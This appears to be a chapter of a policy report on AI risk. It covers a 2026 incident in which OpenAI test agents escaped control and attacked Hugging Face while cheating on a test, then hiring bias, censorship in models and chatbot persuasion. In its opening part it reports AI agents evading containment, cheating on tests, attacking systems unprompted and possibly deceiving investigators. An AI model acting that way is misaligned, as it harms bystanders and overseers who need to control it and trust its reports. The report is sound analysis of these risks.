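The invented company's accident fits Perrow's account. An unlucky name, an open connection and a false statement in the instructions were each fairly harmless, but nobody foresaw their combined effect. OpenAI's case is harder to reconcile with the view that such accidents are inevitable, because people had warnings and could have acted on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the alert on 27 June led staff to the message board. OpenAI says that the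 leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not understand the board's significance, whereas on an aircraft carrier the person who saw the first sign could have stopped all operations.

High reliability may be harder to achieve in an AI company than on an aircraft carrier. Carrier crews spend years learning how the same aircraft behave, but frontier developers replace their models every few months and test each new one because nobody yet knows what it can do.

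### What a near miss can show

The July incident falls far below the legal thresholds. Nobody died, and the costs of rebuilding servers and paying lawyers seem unlikely to approach $1 billion. A model that had escaped its developer's control carried out a cyberattack without human direction, which is behaviour that California's SB 53 describes, but the attack did not cause the harm the law requires. However, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk rather than catastrophe, so an event without victims can still be evidence that a developer's work carries such a risk. The same is true of systemic risk under the EU's definition. The incident was minor by Tran's test, because two companies and their contractors dealt with it.

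Before July, it was reasonable to doubt that agents would attack a real company without anyone asking them to, or that hundreds would coordinate to do it. July's near miss proved that both are possible. It also showed that several safeguards do not work.

Public evidence is a weaker basis for estimating how often accidents with autonomous systems will happen or how bad the next one will be. Such estimates require a reliable count of similar events, but companies decide for themselves what to publish. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had disclosed 27 of these cases. If this is true, the public record covers about a third of them.

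Several factors may have kept the damage small. Most of the agents' actions failed, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, noticed that every destructive command they sent to its cloud systems was only a simulation. The agents were looking for information about a test, and destroying the systems would not have helped them find it. Hugging Face also detected the intrusion with its own AI tools.

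Forlini suggests that the next such attack might hit a bank or a hospital. The agents had a reason to go to Hugging Face, since it seemed likely to hold material about their test, and a hospital would not. In Anthropic's incidents, however, the model that scanned 9,000 targets broke into a company unrelated to its task, and the software that ran on 15 systems reached whoever happened to install it, so a hospital could have been among those affected. To cause a catastrophe, the agents would still have had to damage something that patients depended on, probably in many places at once. None of the known incidents came close to that.

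METR wants investigators of such incidents to determine, among other things, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Its own investigators had six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the evidence, including one that had taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. They do not believe that agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

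Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is possible, but the incident is weak evidence for it, because agents that cheat clumsily, at enormous length and for no gain seem quite likely to give further warnings.

The capacity to respond to such an incident depends on politics as well as engineering. Schneier, a security expert, thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. The public did not know who was responsible for five days after Hugging Face's announcement, and found out because OpenAI investigated its own systems and called Hugging Face. A company in a hostile country might not call, or its government might not let it. The victim's government might then mistake the accident for a deliberate attack,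 which could make it hard for any one state to handle even if it did little physical damage.

The actual case involved a smaller dependence on foreign technology. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that safety filters on commercial models blocked analysis of the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China.

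### What 272 experts think

If incidents cannot show how likely a catastrophe is, expert surveys can offer an estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), an MIT-led survey, asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the average estimate was a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are.

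For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The death toll is 20,000 times California's threshold, but the financial loss is only 100 times larger. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and the United States coped with it, though not very well. An expert who assigned 10% to the catastrophic level may have been thinking of an event that was very expensive but not very deadly, and the averages do not distinguish expensive events from deadly ones.

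Most of the 24 categories are not about accidents either. Weapons and cyberattacks (21%) covers misuse, and concentration of power (18%) is a structural risk. The highest figure, 21.5%, is for "dangerous capabilities", which the survey defines to include harm from malicious people, models with the wrong goals and malfunctions. The survey therefore gives no separate estimate for premise 2.

The sample has limits, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. The other participants came through professional networks and a self-nomination form. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America. Each rated only the risks in their own field, so as few as 34 people judged some categories. People who choose to work on a danger also tend to think it serious. The experts saw one another's answers and reasons over three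 rounds between September and November 2025, and could revise their own. They still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, and an average hides that disagreement.

The form of the question may also have raised the estimates. Psychologists have found that people who must divide probability among several listed options tend to give each a similar share. With five levels of harm, an equal share is 20%, so someone with no idea of the answer would assign 20% to catastrophe. This might help explain why all 24 risks stayed above 5% even when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take sensible precautions. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, but those were for the deaths of 800 million people, so the different definitions explain part of the gap.

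Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", so a cost-benefit calculation should not treat "10%" as a rate derived from past accidents. The ranking of risks is probably more reliable than the percentages. The survey is also decent evidence that specialists do not regard catastrophe as far-fetched, and they answered months before the July incident.

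### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent sceptics of such forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity or the internet. They argue that its effects will be large but will take decades to arrive, because hospitals, banks and power companies are slow to trust new tools with important work. That leaves time to find faults while the stakes are low. They doubt that a system would gain dangerous powers without first proving reliable in less important jobs.

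They also expect ordinary safety engineering to work on AI. Operators can monitor a system, limit its access to what it needs and install circuit breakers that shut it down. Companies have commercial reasons to do so. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has prospered with a careful approach, while Cruise collapsed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. On this view, policy should make society more resilient to failures of all kinds rather than organise it around a catastrophe that may never happen.

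The July incident supports part of this. OpenAI staff misjudged an alert, and one team did not know what another had seen, both of which are familiar kinds of security failure. OpenAI reports that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged many of the agents' actions, and that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems when it tested them with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Its remedies are mostly better isolation and monitoring, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

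The argument from slow adoption holds up less well, because the accident happened inside the developer's own testing programme, before any customer had adopted the main model involved. The agents took their access rather than being granted it after proving reliable. Caution among customers delays accidents where they use AI, but it does not stop a model from leaving the laboratory on its own.

Commercial incentives to prevent harm are also weaker when the victim is a bystander. Cruise's victim was a pedestrian, but the car was identifiable as Cruise's, and California suspended the company's permits within weeks. Hugging Face, by contrast, could not identify its attacker, and the organisations in Anthropic's cases did not know they had been attacked. A developer has less reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace to it, at least until a regulator or a court makes it investigate.

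Ajeya Cotra of METR has a more basic objection to relying on better engineering. She told Axios that securing the test environment alone is a "losing battle", because the agents will be far more capable in six months and will look for gaps if they still tend to cheat. She wants developers to train models that do not try to cheat, under common, enforced rules. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that defenders will have better AI too, as Hugging Face did, but OpenAI had plenty of AI in July and still took almost two weeks to notice what its own agents were doing.

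## Algorithmic bias at global scale

Premise 3 is that AI repeats one system's biases in many countries. Algorithmic bias is a computer system's tendency to treat some people worse than others for reasons irrelevant to the decision. For example, a hiring program is biased if it marks people down for having graduated thirty years ago, but not if its errors are random. Political slant in chatbots is a separate problem, covered under premise 4.

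"Global scale" can mean at least three things here:

- One biased system serves a very large number of people. A chatbot that advises women to ask for lower salaries will do so in every country where women use it.
- Many institutions share one system. An applicant whom it misjudges gets the same rejection from every employer.
- People use a system in a language or culture that its developers did not have in mind. A chatbot might give sound medical advice in English and poor advice in Hausa.

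A woman who gets bad salary advice from a chatbot can still ask a friend or try another chatbot, but a job applicant has no alternative if every local employer uses the same hiring program.

### Outcome homogenization

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. One possible result is outcome homogenization, which Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, defined and proposed a way to measure. They take the share of people whom every decision-maker fails and divide it by the share they would expect if the failures were independent:

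ratio = (observed share failed by everyone) ÷ (failure rate of the first × failure rate of the second × … × failure rate of the last)

A ratio of 1 means that the overlap is no greater than chance would produce.

Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the errors are independent, all five employers reject 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of the applicants, which is 32 people. If the employers share one model, all five reject the same 20%, which is 20,000 people, or 625 times as many. The employers make 100,000 wrongful rejections in both cases, but with the shared model they all fall on the same 20,000 people.

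The ratio measures how concentrated the failures are, not how many people they affect, so a regulator would need to know both. If each employer wrongly rejected only 1% of applicants, a shared model would give a ratio of 100 million but would shut out 1,000 people instead of 20,000.

Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether systems that share parts fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably increased this homogenization. Sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. Fine-tuning the model led to less homogenization than training only a simple new layer on top. Two products built on the same base model therefore won't necessarily reject the same people.

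### Different models, similar decisions

The worked example assumes that all five employers use an identical model, which is the extreme case. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people independently, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, made by five companies, about 20% got none. Some of these people were probably rightly rejected as unsuited to the job, but models also agree when they are wrong. On one multiple-choice test, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more.

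*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) looked for the source of this agreement in ten open-weight models from American, Chinese, French and Emirati developers. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. If each model's preference were a coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The models excluded 5.6% of applicants before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, and 17.3% after it.

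Most of this increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. Age bias explains most of the remaining inequality. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, and eight of the ten models became less favourable to older people during post-training. An employer who replaced an American model with a Chinese one might therefore keep much the same bias. The test used fairly small models and short profiles instead of full résumés, so the percentages may not apply to real hiring.

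*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real hiring, using records from pymetrics, an American company whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The records cover 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of those who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. When the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment with fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, they found no more total rejections than independent decisions would produce.

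Employers in the data seldom used exactly the same model, but they did rely on the same game results for each applicant, because people could play only once every 330 days. One poor result could therefore count against someone at several companies. The study has no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so the 4% is not a rate of wrongful rejection. Each of the 939 people in the simulation passed at least 52 of the 495 models, so the software shut no one out completely, but real applicants apply for far fewer than 495 jobs.

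### Names and dialects

Findings about which groups AI models disfavour can go out of date quickly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of job applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or White name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, approved the White applicants 2.1 percentage points more often, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points economists had found among large American employers. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points.

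The evidence on lending is thinner. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage that also changed only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Asking a model to rank people rather than rate them affected the results about as much as the names did.

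However, names may be the wrong thing to test. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found that 19 models from nine organisations were slightly more likely to call a person hireable if the name was typically Black. He then gave the models the same short self-introductions in standard American English and in African American English. Every model rated the African American English versions less hireable, by an average of 31 percentage points. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for and left the others. The hiring result rests on only 15 pairs of texts, and it does not show that the models are worse than human recruiters, who may also penalise the dialect.

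All these tests use American names, dialects or job data. A model might treat applicants differently by caste in India or by ethnic group in Kenya, and an American audit would not detect either. Premise 3 is about bias in many countries, so this is a serious gap in the evidence for it.

### Languages and cultures

Studies of language test the third meaning of global scale more directly. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares models on seven kinds of task, including arithmetic and translation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages, and the gap was wider in mathematics, at 82.4 and 59.9. The likely cause is a shortage of training text. African languages make up less than 0.5% of one large collection of non-English web pages. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.1, so the gap may now be smaller.

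Poor performance in a language does not necessarily mean that a model lacks information about the culture. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about African cultures. The model scored 78.7% in English and 76.3% in the local languages, but the gap was 13 and 11 points on two more general tests.

Safety training could also fail to carry over from English to other languages. Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies, including ones from Singapore, Japan and Kenya, tested two older open-weight models with requests for harmful help in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. The models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages. Their defences against deliberate trickery were weaker, and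 at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is more pessimistic. It examined activity inside models and found that harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili mostly produced less than 10% of the signal that accompanies a refusal in English. Swahili and Kiswahili are the same language, so the two results seem to conflict. But a weak signal may still be enough to produce a refusal, and the models tested may differ. The joint test is the better guide to what users experience because people read the models' answers, but most languages had few reviewers.

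Translating an English safety test can carry one country's assumptions into another. Canadian reviewers noticed that a question meant to catch copyright violations was about T. S. Eliot's poetry, which is out of copyright in Canada. A model that refused to help would have passed the test, even though the request was legal there.

### Would a variety of systems be fairer?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the worry about shared hiring algorithms excluding people from every job is mostly mistaken. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere takes the next person on its list, so one rejection does not lead to rejection everywhere. Sharing an algorithm changes which ten people are left out, but there is no general reason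 to expect them to come from one social group.

The simulations by Kim and colleagues partly support this. When all firms used the same model, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. Employers did worse, since the best-qualified applicants were less likely to be hired than under the other arrangements that used language models. Kleinberg and Raghavan had already shown that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for any one firm.

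The argument from a fixed number of jobs is sound, but it doesn't apply to lending, because banks can turn away everyone below a cut-off without lending the money to somebody else. Even in hiring, it matters whether the same people are rejected every year. One person out of work for five years is probably worse off than five people each out of work for one, because long unemployment makes the next interview harder to get. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that people excluded by a shared system could reasonably object to it if an easy alternative, such as some random selection, would spread opportunities more widely.

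Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a shared system may be easier to check and correct, because its results can be traced to a single ranking. Tests for bias using applicants' names support them. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White applicants in 2023, but its GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap by race or sex in 2026. American employers still favoured White names in an experiment published in 2022, almost two decades after a well-known study drew attention to the problem. A shared system can therefore be less biased than the people it replaces, at least on what auditors measure.

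Someone still has to look for the right bias before it can be corrected, as the dialect results suggest, and the correction won't reach open-weight copies that nobody updates. Auditors also need data. Pymetrics supplied its records voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same.

### Slow harm and catastrophic risk

The pymetrics study gives some idea of what large-scale bias looks like. Some positions had large racial gaps in the software's recommendations. If it had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions as often as the most successful group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward over four years. The harm accumulated gradually over that period, and the applicants had no obvious way to discover it.

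One view is that such harm should not be classed as a catastrophic risk. Rules for catastrophes rely on thresholds, incident reports and emergency plans, none of which are much use without an incident. A government can also usually deal with a biased hiring tool by fining the employer or banning the tool. The harm would then not count as catastrophic by Tran's definition.

The opposite view is that the speed of a harm is a poor guide to its size. Twenty years of lost careers would be as hard to reverse as many accidents are. Tran allows for catastrophes that unfold gradually through cultural and informational effects. Bias and accidents also share a cause, dependence on a few developers, and both are easiest to fix before release.

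The total effect of bias could become very large, but regular audits would address it better than emergency powers, so there is little to gain from applying the same rules to bias as to accidents. The claim that bias accumulates slowly also rests mainly on theory. The pymetrics records cover four years, and the other hiring studies are tests or simulations that do not follow people over time.

### Rules against bias

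The table applies the four tests to rules in the EU, the United States and China as of December 2026.

| Rules | Scope | Duty | Reach | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk tier | Partial: bias in each system, but not outcome homogenization | Pass from December 2027; fail until then | Partial: includes foreign systems used in the EU, but exempts many older ones | Partial: regulators have no high-risk duties to enforce yet |
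| US discrimination law | Partial: protected groups only | Pass | Partial: excludes foreigners applying for jobs abroad | Partial: depends heavily on private lawsuits |
| China's data and generative AI rules | Partial: discrimination, but not outcome homogenization | Pass | Partial: protects people in China | Pass on paper: regulators can impose large fines |

The AI Act's high-risk tier covers uses that can seriously affect people's lives, including hiring, education, credit scoring and migration. Developers must check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety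 rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

The delay has a lasting effect because the Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company could start selling a biased hiring tool in 2027 and remain exempt by leaving it largely unchanged. Another amendment should help because it widens the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers cannot compare how a system treats ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them, and about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics records had not stated their race.

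Even after 2027, the Act's requirements will apply to each system separately, so ten employers could use ten compliant tools and still reject the same people. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits that would show how closely different firms' biases match.

American discrimination law already applies to AI. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can require an employer to justify a practice that disadvantages a racial group or one sex, even if nobody intended it, and a separate law covers age. Under the "four-fifths rule", regulators look more closely if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. The overall pymetrics success rates were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 90%, which passes the test. But Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that about 11% of positions failed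 the test for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its guidance appears to let vendors pool data from many employers, which would hide such gaps.

The federal government has become a less reliable enforcer because a 2025 executive order put the doctrine of unintended discrimination under review, but private lawsuits continue. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. The case matters for shared systems because the defendant is the supplier, not the employer. The case would not help someone whom every program rejects for a reason unrelated to a protected characteristic, such as an unusual way of playing a game.

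China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. It also lets people refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Separate rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to prevent discrimination when they choose training data and design algorithms. The rules list region and occupation among the grounds for discrimination, which many Western laws leave out. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not protect a job applicant in Brazil when the employer uses a downloaded Chinese model.

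### Complaints across borders

Suppose an employer in Nairobi screens applicants with an American company's model, which wrongly rejects a fifty-year-old accountant. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 restricts decisions made entirely by machines, so she could complain to the Kenyan regulator about the employer. American discrimination law would not help her, because it does not cover foreigners applying for jobs outside the United States. The Council of Europe's convention also addresses discrimination, but Kenya has not signed it.

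She would have more options in Spain. Cooley notes that the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market. The Act also lets anyone complain to a national regulator about a suspected breach, although complaints about the high-risk duties must wait until those duties take effect. Her rights therefore depend much more on where she applies for work than on where the developer is based.

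The accountant would have to suspect that a machine had treated her unfairly before she could complain to anyone. Brian Hood could see what ChatGPT had written about him, but a rejection letter would not show her whether the software was biased against her age or what other employers' software had decided. Someone would have to compare thousands of applications to find a pattern of age bias, and none of the three sets of rules requires anyone to do so across employers.

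## Control over information across borders

Premise 4 concerns information control, the power to shape what people elsewhere can find, say or come to believe. The accountant in Nairobi at least knew that someone had turned her down, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about a foreign government may never suspect that the answer left something out. Several other things resemble information control:

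- An ordinary error is nobody's choice. ChatGPT's false story about Brian Hood, for example, did not serve anyone's purpose.
- Misinformation is false or misleading content from any source. Information control can work without it, through silence or a one-sided selection of true facts.
- Lawful moderation also limits what people can find, so the boundary is less clear. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb follows a narrow rule that people can read and challenge. Moderation comes closer to control when the rule is secret, or when it shields whoever wrote it from criticism.

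### Censorship built into a model

A developer can remove text from the training data, train the model to refuse or change the subject, or add a separate filter that blocks answers in the hosted service. The downloaded weights don't include the filter, but they retain the effects of the first two methods.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, mostly 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, refusal rates for the four Chinese models ranged from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan, with DeepSeek at 36%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time.

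Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. But two of the other Chinese models did no worse than the American ones.

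The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology does not explain it well. The gap remained when the questions were in English. Pan and Xu caution that they have not proved Chinese regulation is the cause. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before China's 2023 rules on generative AI, refused least, but it also came from a university, which may have mattered more.

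*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) isolates the political trigger more precisely by comparing ten models' responses to requests that differed only in whether the activity took place in China, abroad or in a fictional setting. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the version set in China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests for criticism, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Pan and other political scientists had found the same pattern in China's censorship of social media more than a decade earlier. The difference in refusals between settings also appeared in open-weight models, which suggests that some of the censorship is built into the weights and spreads with them.

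Neither study measured what users came to believe. Pan and Xu argue that the harm falls mostly on people who know little about a subject, because they ask in order to learn and may not recognise an evasive answer. Non-political questions can also trigger refusals. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* adds that Chinese speakers abroad can be exposed to censorship that would otherwise mainly affect people in China.

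### State media in training data

A government can also influence models it does not regulate through the text they learn from. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence in six linked studies. They found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, that matched text from state-coordinated media. These were only 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language documents, but the share reached 24% among some of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

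To test whether such text matters, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on it. After 6,400 documents, the model's answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the training had no effect. The researchers could not inspect commercial models' training data, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the main local language also tended to favour the government more where the press was less free.

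The Llama experiment is the strongest of the six because it isolates a cause, although the model was small and old. The comparison between languages could partly reflect how ordinary people write in Chinese, especially if they censor themselves. All six studies examine what models contain or say, so the effect on users' opinions remains a guess. There is some reason to worry, because chatbot users often cannot see who published the information they are given, whereas newspaper readers usually can. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA (2026), his university's school of public affairs, that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

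State media can affect AI models without any government intending it. Fortune (2026) reports no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models. If nobody intended the effect, "influence" is a better word than "control", but a government that learns how it works has a reason to publish more. Speakers of small languages are the most exposed because there is less other text to dilute state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state media articles in web data. It finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the data in Uyghur, the language of a minority that China has detained in large numbers.

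### Persuasion campaigns

Foreign governments could also use chatbots to argue with voters directly. The best evidence of how well this might work comes from experiments in Britain, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In these, 76,977 adults discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The conversations averaged nine minutes and moved opinion by about 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

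The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to offer plenty of evidence, which worked better than psychological techniques. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points. About 30% of the factual claims in conversations using that combination were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

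A campaign might not need a frontier model. A version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A government could therefore avoid depending on an American company for the chatbot itself. In the experiment, however, the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations through OpenAI's service.

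These experiments measured changes in people's opinions, unlike the studies of censorship and state media. But the participants were paid to take a survey, while a real campaign would have to find people willing to discuss politics with an unfamiliar chatbot for nine minutes. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models, and that the models had not helped any of them gain a much larger audience. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is only mildly reassuring.

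### A developer's own choices

A private developer can shape a chatbot's answers without government involvement. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, which briefly altered what Grok told people in every country where they used it.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examines how 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models answered questions about political figures in the six official UN languages. The study counted refusals as hard censorship, and the omission or playing down of key facts as soft censorship. It found censorship in all three groups of models, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. It analysed only the answers, so it does not show whether users noticed anything missing.

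A model's caution can look like censorship to outside observers. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests how 19 models respond to requests that an influence campaign might make, includes 50 accurate claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the models treated these claims much like other political topics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests involving critical claims but only 70% of those involving harmless ones, which suggests that it is wary of politics in general. Fortune reports that Claude scored 94% on Anthropic's own test of political even-handedness, but an even-handed model can still decline to discuss many topics.

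A developer may also change a model's influence without meaning to. In the British experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to later training, whose details they could not see.

### Can people just ask another model?

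One objection to premise 4 is that people can now use many competing models that omit different things. If each provider's omissions mostly concern its own country, as Noels and colleagues found, two models from different countries should together cover more than either does alone. A student in Brazil who gets an evasive answer about Liu Xiaobo from DeepSeek can ask ChatGPT for free. Before chatbots, few people had access to so many foreign sources in their own language.

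This is convincing for people who suspect that something is missing and are free to look elsewhere. But China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, which limits the options of the people who face the most censorship. Many people elsewhere never choose a model, because it is built into a search engine or a company's customer service. Pan and Xu point out that foreign firms building on Chinese models could pass on the censorship without knowing it.

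Competition also does little to correct slanted training data. Rival companies collect much of the same web, so a second model's answer in Uyghur may repeat the first one's bias. Competition does nothing to stop persuasion campaigns, which can use the competing models too. Still, it probably widens what most people can learn. A government worried about foreign control over information would do better to keep many models available than to promote one national model, because that would give the government the same control it fears others having.

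### The Grok images

In December 2025, users of the social network X found that they could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated three million images of women and children within days (LexisNexis, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the images showed child sexual abuse.

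Governments responded quickly but in very different ways. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports most of the responses below.

| Place | Response |
|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Banned Grok |
| United Kingdom | The regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, which reached its decision stage in October 2026 |
| France | Widened an existing inquiry and raided X's Paris offices |
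| India | Demanded compliance reports |
| Brazil | The chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images |
| EU | Ordered X to keep its documents, then opened a formal case on 26 January, still open in December |
| California | The attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter |

xAI responded by preventing Grok from making sexualised deepfakes in places where they are illegal. Just Security considers this a failure of international coordination. That is partly fair, because a user in a permissive country can still alter a photograph of a woman in a strict one. But it also means that national laws changed the company's conduct where they existed, at least officially. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still made such images even when users said that the people in them had not consented.

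The episode doesn't fit the definition of information control well. The main harm was sexual abuse and humiliation, which did not depend on anyone believing the pictures. There is a weaker link through speech, because a woman who expects strangers to digitally undress her in her photographs may stop posting. But nothing suggests that xAI wanted that result, and the term would lose its meaning if it covered every harmful model output. The governments' responses are more relevant, since a state that blocks a chatbot also controls what people can find.

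Malaysia's and Indonesia's bans on Grok made it harder for people there to create the images, but also cut off everything else Grok could tell them, including about their own governments. Both countries restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards, so the bans worked mainly as pressure and probably did little harm. China's block on ChatGPT, by contrast, has lasted for years and keeps out political answers the government dislikes. An order to switch off only Grok's image editing would have been better than either country's ban, since it would have dealt with the abuse and left the rest of the chatbot available.

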